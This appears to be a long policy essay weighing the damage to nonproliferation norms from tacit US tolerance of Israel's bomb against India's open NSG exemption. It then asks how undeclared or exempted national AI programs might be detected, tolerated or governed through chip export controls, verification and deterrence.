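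The ban on commercial whaling, agreed in 1982, fared worse. Whaling countries at first argued over its exemptions, such as the one for scientific research. From the 1990s, they and several Caribbean and African governments increasingly rejected the ban itself. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann blamed aggressive campaigns, American threats of sanctions, and the lack of a body to settle disputes. Accusations of hypocrisy made things worse, because the United States lectured whalers while its people ate large amounts of meat and its government did little about the Kyoto climate agreement. Whaling had still not increased much by 2013, so a norm can lose support well before states stop obeying it. Japan left the whaling commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

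*International Norm Disputes* (2023) extended the comparison to six norms, including the ban on torture and two historical cases, privateering and the transatlantic slave trade. It reached much the same conclusion but warned that disputes over how a norm applies can also do harm if they become permanent. In the modern cases, governments moved towards rejecting a norm when they thought international institutions were treating them unfairly.

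Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff (2024), in *Contestation from within*, examined two of those cases more closely. After the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Sudan's president in 2009, African opposition to the court's duty to prosecute hardened and spread across the continent, partly because the court and the UN Security Council did not respond to the criticism. The American challenge to the torture ban during the "war on terror" did not spread. The researchers attribute this to the human rights bodies, which were less hierarchical and left more room for argument.

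Arab governments' complaints about Israel show several of these warning signs. The complaints have gone on for decades, and the procedure looks unfair to those governments because the consensus rule lets the United States refuse any deadline for acting on the 1995 resolution. No court or committee can decide whether the resolution's sponsors kept their word.

But Arab governments are still arguing over application. They want more countries, above all Israel, to join the NPT, which is nearly the opposite of rejecting it. Egypt's refusal to take on new duties is a small step towards rejection. Lesch and colleagues warn, though, that arguments over application can conceal deeper objections, so Egypt's continued support for the treaty doesn't rule them out.

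India moved in the other direction. Its leaders had disputed the NPT's validity since 1967, when they called it "nuclear apartheid", according to Perkovich. The exemption gave India a reason to argue instead that it met the standards. India has not given up its objections, and ISDP's *After the India-US Civil Nuclear Agreement* (2022) found that its nuclear status was still far from normal. But India wants to join the NSG, so it has more to gain from defending export controls than from attacking them.

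Lantis (2011), in *Irrational Exuberance?*, saw a larger change in India's deal, arguing that political leaders had helped redefine the nonproliferation norm and that it might be evolving in a new direction. On one reading, suppliers would judge a country by whether it behaves responsibly instead of whether it has joined the treaty. The Strategist's *India's quest to normalise its nuclear status* describes this approach and the objection that admitting India to the NSG would reward the kind of behavior the group was founded to stop. Someone must also decide which countries count as responsible, and in 2008 the United States had largely made that decision before the other suppliers voted.

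### Hypocrisy

Norms can survive a good deal of hypocrisy. Sovereignty has lasted for centuries even though states have repeatedly violated it while professing to respect it, a pattern the political scientist Stephen Krasner called "organized hypocrisy." This helps the case for silence, since a government that hides its exceptions at least admits that the rule deserves respect.

Both accommodations left the United States open to the charge of a double standard, but India's also eased an older grievance, that rich countries withheld technology from poorer ones. Silence about Israel's bomb does nothing to ease it. In September 2005 Perkovich wrote that it looked like "the height of hypocrisy" to refuse a developing country technology in the name of the NPT while doing little about the nuclear powers' own promises to disarm. He found it telling that developing countries had not denounced the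 American plan, although an Iranian official had already complained of a double standard. Many poorer countries seemed to care more about being denied technology than about India's bomb.

American officials can also defend India's treatment in public, as Burns did when he said he was proud of the double standard. Other governments can then dispute his reasons. Officials cannot give any reason for treating Israel differently without admitting that it has the bomb.

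The argument for openness is weaker on setting limits, because an exemption can be entirely public and still give the public little chance to shape it. Perkovich recounts that a few senior American and Indian officials designed the 2005 bargain and consulted little, because they knew that a longer review would weaken it. By the time anyone else could suggest conditions, Bush and Singh had staked their credibility on the plan. Perkovich proposed a narrower exception that would let India buy fuel but not new reactors, so that countries that accepted full inspection would still get something India did not. Nobody in power took up the proposal.

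### The two cases side by side

The table compares the damage on six measures. The last column shows which accommodation did more.

| Measure | Tolerance of Israel | Exemption of India | More damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules changed | None | American law and NSG export policy, for one named country | India |
| Imitation by other suppliers | None known | China's later reactors for Pakistan, which also had older causes | India |
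| Treaty diplomacy | Unkept promises of 1995 and 2010; no agreed document in 2015 | A further reason for Pakistan to block a ban on making bomb material | Israel |
| Honest enforcement at home | Presidents avoid findings under the aid laws, and officials may not discuss the program | Open votes in Congress, despite one premature certification | Israel |
| Limits obtained | No announced test or declaration; no inspection of Dimona | Eight more reactors under inspection and a weak Additional Protocol; no ceiling on the arsenal | Israel, narrowly |
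| States that moved towards the bomb | Iraq and perhaps Libya, but mostly because of the bomb itself | No new state; Pakistan enlarged its arsenal | Unclear |

Tolerance of Israel does worse on three measures and India's exemption on two, but this count doesn't settle which route did more damage, because changing a written rule may matter more than getting slightly weaker limits, and several of the harms have other causes.

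The two routes are closest when compared by the limits each placed on the country's nuclear program. Israel's restraint about testing and announcing its bomb probably did more for regional stability than India's eight inspected reactors did in South Asia. But inspectors can check the reactors, while Israel's restraint depends on an understanding that outsiders cannot read. If the 1979 flash was an Israeli nuclear test, Israel may have broken that understanding without any penalty.

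The two routes differ more clearly in American enforcement. Congress knew it was excusing India's bomb and could have voted no, whereas it passes aid for Israel without any official statement about Israel's bomb. Pakistan's case shows that even a law requiring annual certification does not guarantee honest enforcement.

### What two cases can show

With only two cases, nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the route from the effect of the country. Israel is a close American ally with hostile neighbors, while India is huge, and the United States wanted it as a partner against China. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion* (Lesch and Zimmermann, 2025) reviews explanations of why norms weaken, including power, precedent, stigma and institutional design. Israel and India differ on nearly all of these.

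The United States also did not have a free choice between the two routes. India had tested openly in 1998, so it could not have had an arrangement like Israel's in 2008. The realistic alternative was to lift sanctions, as Washington had already begun to do in 1998, but still refuse to sell India reactors. That would have left the supply rule intact, but eight more reactors would have stayed closed to inspectors. An open exemption for Israel in 1969 would have required an announcement that might have driven Egypt and others away from the treaty.

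The treaty's age also matters. When Nixon met Meir in 1969, it was not yet in force, and an announced Israeli bomb could have persuaded undecided governments that it was already failing. Even by May 1974 it had only 78 members, by Smetana and O'Mahoney's count. When India received its exemption in 2008, the treaty had about 190 members, which included nearly every government.

The understanding with Israel has also had almost forty more years to do damage, and India's exemption looks worse when the two are compared at the same age. India's exemption had been in place for 18 years in September 2026. The Israeli understanding reached that age in 1987, when Egypt had already ratified the NPT and the promises of 1995 and 2010, later broken, were still years away. By then it had done little damage to treaty diplomacy, apart perhaps from causing some of Egypt's long delay in ratifying. In its own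 first 18 years, India's exemption has changed American law and NSG policy and given China an excuse to sell reactors to Pakistan.

The damage from tolerating Israel may have come late because tacit tolerance weakens norms gradually, each time the enforcer makes a promise or passes a law and then avoids applying it to a friendly state. An open exemption does much of its damage at once, when governments read the new rule. But the damage from tolerating Israel may also have come late simply because the NPT's original term ran out in 1995. That gave Arab governments unusual leverage over the other members, which they would have used however long Israel's bomb had been tolerated.

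The cases also affect each other. The Forward's *In Plane Sight* reported in 2006 that critics expected India's deal to provoke complaints about double standards and draw unwelcome attention to Israel's arsenal. Some of Israel's American supporters still urged Congress to approve the deal, which on its face set a good precedent for Israel. Twenty years later, Castro and his colleagues cited India's exemption when they asked Rubio to end the silence about Israel. Some resentment over double standards therefore comes from both cases and can't be divided exactly between them.

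### How the ranking depends on the weights

A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on what one values. Suppose that 0 means no damage and 3 means severe damage. On supply rules, India's exemption might score 2, because it made an exception to the main rule and helped China to make another, but the rule still stands against other holdouts. Tolerance of Israel scores 0. On treaty politics, tolerance of Israel might score 2 and India's exemption 1. If supply rules get a share *w* of the total weight and treaty politics gets the rest, the totals are:

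- India: 2*w* + (1 − *w*) = 1 + *w*
- Israel: 2(1 − *w*) = 2 − 2*w*

The two routes' damage totals are equal when *w*, the weight given to supply rules, is one third. For anyone who gives supply rules more weight than that, India's exemption did more damage.

The scores are judgments, and changing one can matter more than changing the weights. If Israel's score on treaty politics rises to 3, India's exemption comes out worse only if supply rules get more than half the weight. If Israel's score falls to 1, India's exemption comes out worse however little weight supply rules get. A critic could defend the lower score by arguing that the United States would have protected Israel at NPT conferences even without a private understanding.

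That objection is partly right, but one of the harms depended on American silence. If the United States had openly exempted Israel, it could hardly have sponsored the 1995 resolution without explaining how the two policies fit together. Arab governments might then have voted against making the treaty permanent, but they would not have accepted a promise that the United States was unwilling to enforce. A score of about 2 therefore seems fair.

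Supply rules probably deserve less than a third of the weight. They matter most when they keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from spreading, and the 2008 waiver did not loosen those controls. It allowed trade in inspected reactors and their fuel with India, one of very few countries outside the treaty. Treaty politics, by contrast, involves about 190 governments, whose cooperation the United States needs for inspections, sanctions and any new agreement.

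The waiver did set a precedent. As *Global implications of the U.S.-India deal* observed, all 45 suppliers were complicit in it, so any supplier that objects to the next exception will have to explain why it approved this one. But apart from China's sales to Pakistan, which began long before 2008, no supplier has yet used the precedent to claim an exception for another holdout.

Tolerating Israel's bomb has probably done slightly more damage to nonproliferation norms overall than exempting India, because it has done more to weaken the expectation that the United States will enforce the rules evenly. This is largely because the arrangement with Israel is older. India's exemption did more to weaken the expectation that suppliers will insist on full inspection.

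Neither route seems to have done much damage to the most important norm, that countries should not build nuclear weapons. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, when the NPT opened for signature, people feared that dozens of countries would soon have the bomb. Smetana and O'Mahoney cite a count of 31 countries that have been able to build one. Only ten of them did, and only four of those did so after the treaty was signed.

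## Could an undeclared national AI program be quietly tolerated?

An undeclared AI program is a state-directed effort to build advanced AI whose existence or aim the government does not admit. Nobody has publicly identified one that another government is knowingly ignoring, and governments have not yet agreed on binding limits for such a program to break. The Israeli case can therefore only suggest how tolerance might work if they did. Four conditions helped the silence about Israel's bomb to last:

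- The United States, Israel's patron, knew enough about the program to decide what to do about it.
- Israel could refrain from a clear act, a nuclear test, and still have a usable bomb.
- Few outsiders could prove that the bomb existed.
- Israel and the United States both preferred to say nothing, and Arab governments could use the doubt to avoid responding.

This list is inferred from one long-lived arrangement. Pakistan's shorter arrangement fits the list, since it ended soon after the United States lost its main reason to stay silent.

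If the same conditions matter for AI, Washington could probably overlook an ally's program for years, as long as it was used for research or intelligence. Washington would find it much harder to overlook a program that offered its AI to the public or frightened a powerful rival.

### What outsiders can see

A large AI effort leaves traces in chip purchases, electricity use, buildings, staff and published models. Chips are the easiest to follow because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. Those are probably scattered among many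 owners, so a single hidden program is unlikely to have close to a million.

Buyers of AI chips are easier to identify than the sites where the chips are installed. Epoch AI had located the sites of just 15 percent of the chips, although it was looking only for large sites.

Satellites can help find undeclared data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a site's computing power by the number of H100s, a common Nvidia chip, that would match it. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, and their cooling equipment looks out of place on a fairly small building. Joshua Clymer's software for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Four is a small number, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their estimate of what satellites can find rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, but outsiders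 could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government were actively hiding it.

Whether such a site matters depends on where governments set the limit. The draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training runs above totals that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40 percent of that. Ten thousand of them would then manage about 4 × 10¹⁸ a second, which gives these rough times:

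| Limit on one training run | Time to reach it with 10,000 H100s | With 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 8 years | 10 months |

A site that satellites could barely detect could therefore break the strictest limit within days but would be of little use for breaking the loosest. Governments would also have to lower the limit over time, because better methods keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given ability.

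Electricity records are less revealing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which a utility would almost certainly notice. But high power use alone would not identify an AI program, because the world has about 500 data centers above 10 megawatts, and smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining satellite and infrared images with suppliers' records, news reports and inspections of suspicious sites. Inspections would provide the strongest evidence, but a government outside an agreement would not have to allow them.

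AI research is harder to detect than AI computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says it also appears harder to detect than past secret weapons programs, because its only inputs with a notable physical footprint are chips and data centers, and it needs relatively few chips. Outsiders would have to rely on informants. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, says that even national intelligence agencies may struggle to find a secret project, and expresses the hope that some of the researchers involved will be frightened enough by the work to report it. In Israel's case, the whistleblower Mordechai Vanunu released photographs of Dimona, but the United States remained silent about the Israeli bomb.

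Published models are the easiest trace to check. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes special chips that would keep verifiable records of training runs. Inspectors could then match every public model to a declared run. If they all matched, a large undeclared run would be unlikely. This inference is reasonable for companies, which train models to sell them, but much weaker for an intelligence agency that never meant to publish anything.

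Together, these studies suggest that a government could hide the purpose of a large site more easily than the site itself. American officials saw Dimona before they were sure what it was for. But a reactor and a plant for separating plutonium have few uses, while a data center could be used to forecast the weather or design weapons, so other governments could suspect a secret AI program for years without being able to prove it.

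### What would replace the nuclear test?

A nuclear test made a good line because outsiders would usually notice one, although the flash of 1979 left room for argument.

The nearest AI equivalent to Israel's pledge not to test a nuclear weapon would be a promise not to release a model to the public, and anyone could see if that promise were broken. It would also keep other countries from downloading the model, whereas Israel's pledge only kept them from seeing proof that its bomb worked. But it would not limit what a government could build or use in secret, just as Israel's pledge did not limit its arsenal.

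A ban on military use would address more of what neighbors fear, but it would be very hard to check, because a missile looks the same whether a person or an AI system chose the target. The ban might also come too late. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) mentions that the Pentagon already uses advanced chips in automated targeting projects.

Governments could instead set a capability threshold, such as the ability to break into well-defended networks without human help. This would be closest to the actual danger, but outsiders could not measure it without access to the model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists obtaining other countries' models, possibly by espionage, as one way governments might learn about them. Unlike an Israeli bomb test, crossing the threshold could also happen by accident, because developers often find out what a model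 can do only after training it.

None of these lines does everything a nuclear test did. By analogy with 1969, the most likely arrangement would be a private limit on capabilities, which the patron would check for itself, and a promise not to release or announce the model. Other countries could see only whether the program's owner kept the promise, although the limit on capabilities would matter more.

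### Which programs could stay quiet?

Some AI is valuable mainly because many people use it. A government that wants AI to make its economy more productive, or to earn money abroad, needs millions of users, who will know the AI exists, and a great many chips to serve them. At most, the government could hide a second purpose, such as running a stronger version of the public model for its army.

An AI system for research or intelligence might have only a few hundred users, all with security clearances. Its results might not reveal it either, since a new material could have come from an ordinary laboratory and intelligence agencies rarely disclose how they learned something. Secrecy also has fewer drawbacks for the system's owner than it had for Israel, whose bomb could deter only those who suspected it existed. A system that reads intercepted messages works just as well, and probably better,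 if nobody suspects it exists.

Israel gave up testing in return for being left alone. A government that already wants to hide its AI would find silence easier to keep, but its silence would be less useful to everyone else. It gives up almost nothing by promising not to announce the AI, so a patron would have to ask for something more, such as a private limit on capabilities.

The United States would be well placed to know about an ally's program. American companies design most of the chips it would need and might run its data centers. Tan notes that cloud companies generally say they do not monitor what customers run, though they are technically able to, and that American law lets the government collect intelligence on foreigners abroad from these companies. Washington could learn more about such a program than its visiting teams learned at Dimona.

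The United States might have reasons to keep quiet about an ally's undeclared AI program. The ally might share what it learned with Washington, and public approval would bring requests for the same treatment from other allies. But too many people might know about the program for it to stay secret. In 1969 Nixon and Kissinger could keep their understanding with Israel about its nuclear weapons from most of their own government. An AI program on American chips would involve suppliers, cloud companies and electric utilities, whose employees change jobs and talk to reporters.

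China and the United States have no patron to overlook their AI programs. Each might still keep quiet about something it found in the other's program, to protect its spies or to avoid public demands to move faster. The silence would last only as long as each thought it could keep up with the other.

### The chips that Chinese companies rented abroad

The closest thing to a real test is how the United States has treated Chinese AI companies, although these are not undeclared national programs. Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, are public and popular with foreign developers. But the United States was trying to keep its best chips from Chinese companies, and it was no secret that the companies were using those chips in other countries.

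Since November 2023, exporters have needed an American license to send advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). But the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had decided in 2009 that its rules did not cover cloud computing, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent the use of chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to buy.

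Asia Times recounts a June 2025 Wall Street Journal report that four Chinese engineers had flown to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers, apparently without breaking any law. By November, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asia. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) quotes a data center operator in Singapore who said it was "all legally compliant". In December, Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese company to use 15,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips.

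No rule forbade the rentals, but officials had known about this gap in the law and left it open. Tan writes that the bureau could have added rental conditions to its chip export licenses but never did. The Biden administration wrote a rule that took limited steps against rentals, but the Trump administration dropped it. A House bill to close the gap stalled in the Senate in 2024, and by November 2026 a later version had passed only the House.

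Tan suggests that inaction may have been deliberate. Rentals let American intelligence see what Chinese companies were doing and kept those companies as customers for American technology. They also left Washington with a threat in reserve, though it could carry out that threat only once. These motives are plausible, but Tan infers them from what officials failed to do. Industry pressure and ordinary delay could also explain much of the inaction.

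The bureau closed the gap on 19 November 2026. Under the new rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a license if they know that their chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days to get a license. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s at a little under 16,000 units each. Satellites could not reliably find a site that small, so the rule depends on data centers knowing who their customers are.

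Morrison Foerster also says the rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier rentals. If some of those rentals were already illegal, the government had been overlooking violations, which would look more like tolerance. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), describes "new restrictions" and a "logical extension of existing controls". The bureau would hardly have needed to extend the old controls if they had already covered the rentals.

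The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is closer to what presidents have done for Israel. Investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting the chips themselves to China, which was already illegal. In November 2026, President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on sales to the company to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). That would be a diplomatic reason for not applying the law, much like the reasons for avoiding findings about Israel. But Trump was guessing at Lutnick's motive, and the Commerce and Justice departments said an investigation had been under way since 2024.

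The rentals also lacked the secrecy that protected Israel. Chinese companies promised nothing in return for them, and neither government had to pretend they were not happening. Members of Congress could therefore describe them openly when arguing for a new law, whereas Castro still cannot get an official to confirm that Israel has the bomb. The gap closed about a year after newspapers reported on Alibaba and ByteDance, though publicity was probably only part of the reason.

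The Bureau of Industry and Security now says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and it threatens them with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips.

### Silence under the threat of sabotage

Arab governments could live with an Israeli bomb that nobody confirmed. Rivals might not be willing to live with a secret AI program in the same way. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a system of deterrence with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It would work roughly as follows:

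1. A state that alone had AI far beyond human ability might dominate every other state, or might lose control of it.
2. Rivals therefore watch one another's projects for signs that this is close.
3. If they see such signs, they sabotage the project, starting with milder measures and threatening worse.
4. Because each state expects this, it avoids the most dangerous work or negotiates limits on it.

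In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that fully automated AI research would clearly justify sabotage. They distinguish it from today's research, in which AI only assists people.

The main objection is that rivals might not see the signs. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips and data centers are unreliable guides to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors, and senior officials in Washington said it surprised them. A government with information this poor might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* adds that sabotage might not stop a rival's progress.

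Hendrycks and Khoja reply that bad information is a danger in any race towards such AI, with or without MAIM. They also think that automated research would take months or years to produce a decisive lead, which would give rivals time to respond. MAIM did not create the problem of bad information, but a mistaken guess does more harm when governments have prepared to act on it.

An undeclared program would make such mistakes more likely. Its owner could not invite inspectors or explain in public why a new data center was harmless without first admitting what the data center was for. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state need not specify exactly what would make it attack, just as the United States has never said precisely which cyberattacks would bring nuclear retaliation. This ambiguity leaves a rival unsure how the state would respond, whereas Israel's opacity leaves others unsure what weapons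 it has. If a state with a secret AI program faced a vague threat, it would have to guess what would provoke an attack, while its rival would have to guess what the program could do.

Sabotage would not necessarily end the silence. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that it can deter even if nobody knows who was responsible, so two governments could struggle over a program that neither ever mentioned. Similarly, after Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, and Israel did not admit the attack until 2018. This made it easier for Syria not to retaliate.

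A patron would have a harder choice. If China sabotaged the secret AI program of an American ally, the United States could either ignore the attack or explain what it was defending. It could probably ignore a cyberattack that shut down some servers, but not a missile strike that killed the program's staff.

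## What would a negotiated exemption for an acknowledged AI program look like?

The NSG waiver exempted India from a rule that suppliers had adopted in 1992. A government that announces and defends its AI program does not need a similar exemption, because no treaty yet prohibits states from building advanced AI.

The comparison with India still holds for exports. The suppliers allowed themselves to sell India reactors and fuel, but never gave it permission to have nuclear weapons. The nearest AI equivalent is permission to sell a country large numbers of advanced chips, which governments already bargain over.

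### The rules in December 2026

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain hopes to agree with other governments during its G20 presidency in 2027. Its central principle is that humans must always keep control of AI. Under the outline in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check on them, and AI should serve the public and be kept away from "bad actors".

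A government could accept all four and still build the most powerful AI it could afford. The principle of human control would limit governments only if they agreed that nobody could yet control systems above a certain level. Britain's AI Security Institute has given them some reason to agree. It warns that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But the outline doesn't specify a level. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) adds that the plan needs support from the United States and China. Israel and the United Arab Emirates do not belong to the G20.

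American export controls already bind chip sellers and cover many chips made abroad. According to Morrison Foerster, sellers have needed a license since 19 November 2026 to send advanced chips to several groups of countries the US government is concerned about. The requirement also covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government fears that buyers will pass the chips on. Sales to American-owned companies in those five countries need no license if the seller reports them.

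The United States sets these controls on its own, aims them mainly at China, and changes them often. In January 2026, for instance, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review applications to sell certain chips to China. No other country has agreed to the controls in the way that NPT members agreed to give up the bomb.

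### Three kinds of country

The Biden administration came closest to writing general terms for buying AI chips. On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), sorted countries into three categories. The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips fairly freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could expect a refusal. All other countries, including India, Israel and the Gulf states, fell in between.

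Officials would presume approval of chip exports to each middle-tier country up to a cap equal to about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027. A government could get up to twice as much by giving Washington assurances, but the list of governments that had done so was still empty. The Bureau of Industry and Security planned to post a running total for each country on a public dashboard, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

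A company could get far more by becoming a "validated end user", which meant that American officials had approved it and its data centers in advance. A company from the middle category had to:

- have no ties to military or military intelligence bodies, as export law defined them;
- stop depending on advanced chips and network equipment from China and other embargoed countries;
- meet the security standard that American agencies use for their most sensitive unclassified cloud data, and keep windows out of its server rooms;
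- be able to show that the chips had not left the country, for example by timing their replies to a nearby secure server;
- report its chips and customers every six months, and let officials review its records on site.

Its government also needed an arrangement with Washington. Either side could end the arrangement, and the company might then lose its status.

The rule also controlled the weights of the most capable unpublished models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The rule exempted any model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best published one. This sensibly avoided restricting models no better than those people could already download. But it also let a developer in any country, including China, loosen American controls by publishing a better model.

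Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025). Industry and several American partners had protested against the rule. The bureau did not formally repeal most of it until November 2026, but the government openly ignored it for those 18 months, so nobody can tell whether the three categories would have worked.

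### What the Gulf states got

The Trump administration negotiated with particular countries instead. On 19 November 2025, it approved chip sales to G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* gives the official terms in one short paragraph. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the statement does not describe. The bureau was still "engaging with the companies" about these requirements, so it may not have settled the details when it announced the approval.

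The table compares the approval with what the withdrawn rule offered.

| | Ordinary licenses, January 2025 rule | Validated company, January 2025 rule | G42 and Humain, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | About 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, or up to 100,000 with government assurances | About 100,000 H100s per company in each country by the end of 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, or the equivalent, for each company |
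| Security terms | Set in each license | Long published list | "Rigorous", but unpublished |
| Oversight | Public running total for each country | Half-yearly reports and on-site reviews | Monitoring by the bureau |

Because a GB300 does more than twice the work of an H100, each Gulf company got more computing power from one approval than the old rule's basic allowance for a whole country. A validated company might have bought a similar amount under the old rule, but outsiders could have read what it had promised.

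The UAE then received something closer to India's exemption. A rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 gave it what the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) called "enhanced favorable treatment". The rule removed the UAE from two groups of countries, one that raises concerns about missiles and one that raises concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and added it to a group made up mostly of close American allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives reasons that include the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) also lists the UAE's commitments to protect American technology.

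For AI chips, only approved entities get the favorable treatment. According to the law firm Steptoe, the only approved Emirati companies so far are G42 and its affiliate Core42, and their status expires on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau acts.

Another law firm, Squire Patton Boggs, thinks the UAE's new status "sits oddly" because the country belongs to none of the four groups through which exporting countries coordinate their controls. India was a milder exception when Washington gave it the same favored status in 2018, since it belonged to every group but the NSG.

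Critics asked what the United States got for the upgrade. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) found the answer unclear in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*. Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted the commerce secretary to testify about the rule and its possible risks to national security. In the rule, the bureau promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment with a digital currency issued by a company linked to President Trump's family (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026). Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary inaccurate and argued that the new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

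Al Kaissi may be right about security, but his company benefits from the decision, and the public cannot check the terms of the 2025 approval. The MGX sentence shows why a special arrangement needs published reasons, though it doesn't prove that anyone traded a favor. Without such reasons, a seller can find it hard to refute the suspicion that it sold the exception.

### India does not need a waiver for chips

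Despite its nuclear exemption, India was not among the 18 favored partners in the January 2025 rule, which would have capped its ordinary chip purchases like those of any other country in the middle category. But the bureau never enforced the cap, and India is not among the five countries that the November 2026 rule singled out or in the groups that need licenses. Most sales of advanced chips to India therefore need no American license, unless the chips are for a data center that does a lot of work for Chinese companies.

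In February 2026 India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. Unlike in nuclear trade, India got in before anyone had agreed on a rule that could keep it out. India may be less willing to accept such a rule later, because it would be giving up access it already has.

### A waiver for a middle power

Suppose the exporting governments agree to sell large numbers of advanced chips only to countries that open all their big data centers to inspection and keep training runs below an agreed limit. A middle power with a public AI program and no chip industry wants to keep one military data center closed. The exporters decide to exempt the country, copying India's NSG waiver as closely as they can. No government has negotiated anything like this, so we have to infer its terms from that waiver and the chip rules.

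The waiver would name the country it covers, so that no other could claim the same treatment. India's exemption required votes in Congress and the consent of 45 governments, while the UAE's required only a rule from one American agency. An agency rule could grant an AI exemption much faster, but the next administration could revoke it just as quickly. A government about to spend billions on data centers might well prefer a slower agreement that was harder to undo.

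The country would then make its promises, which might include keeping chips and controlled weights from embargoed states, protecting its data centers from theft, reporting serious incidents, and staying below the training limit at its civil sites. Many of India's promises in 2005 described what it was already doing. An AI list could easily do the same, because most governments will readily promise that humans will stay in control. Exporters should give credit only for promises that change something, such as opening a previously closed data center.

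The country would then divide its data centers into civil and military, as India divided its reactors, and exporters would supply only the civil ones. The validated end-user program had a similar restriction, under which companies could use the chips only at their own approved sites and needed new permission to move them elsewhere, even within the same country.

Separation works worse for data centers than for reactors because the army may want the same models that a civil data center produces for everyone else. A civil reactor's electricity can't be used in a bomb, and its plutonium stays in used fuel that inspectors can count. The American agreement with India extends safeguards to nuclear material produced with American supplies, and an AI waiver could likewise extend its conditions to every model trained on the imported chips. But the army could copy a model's weights without removing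 the original, and inspectors might not notice.

Imported chips would also free the country's other chips for military work, much as critics expected imported uranium to free India's own uranium for bombs. The army could run its translation and logistics work at the civil sites and keep its own machines for work it wanted to hide.

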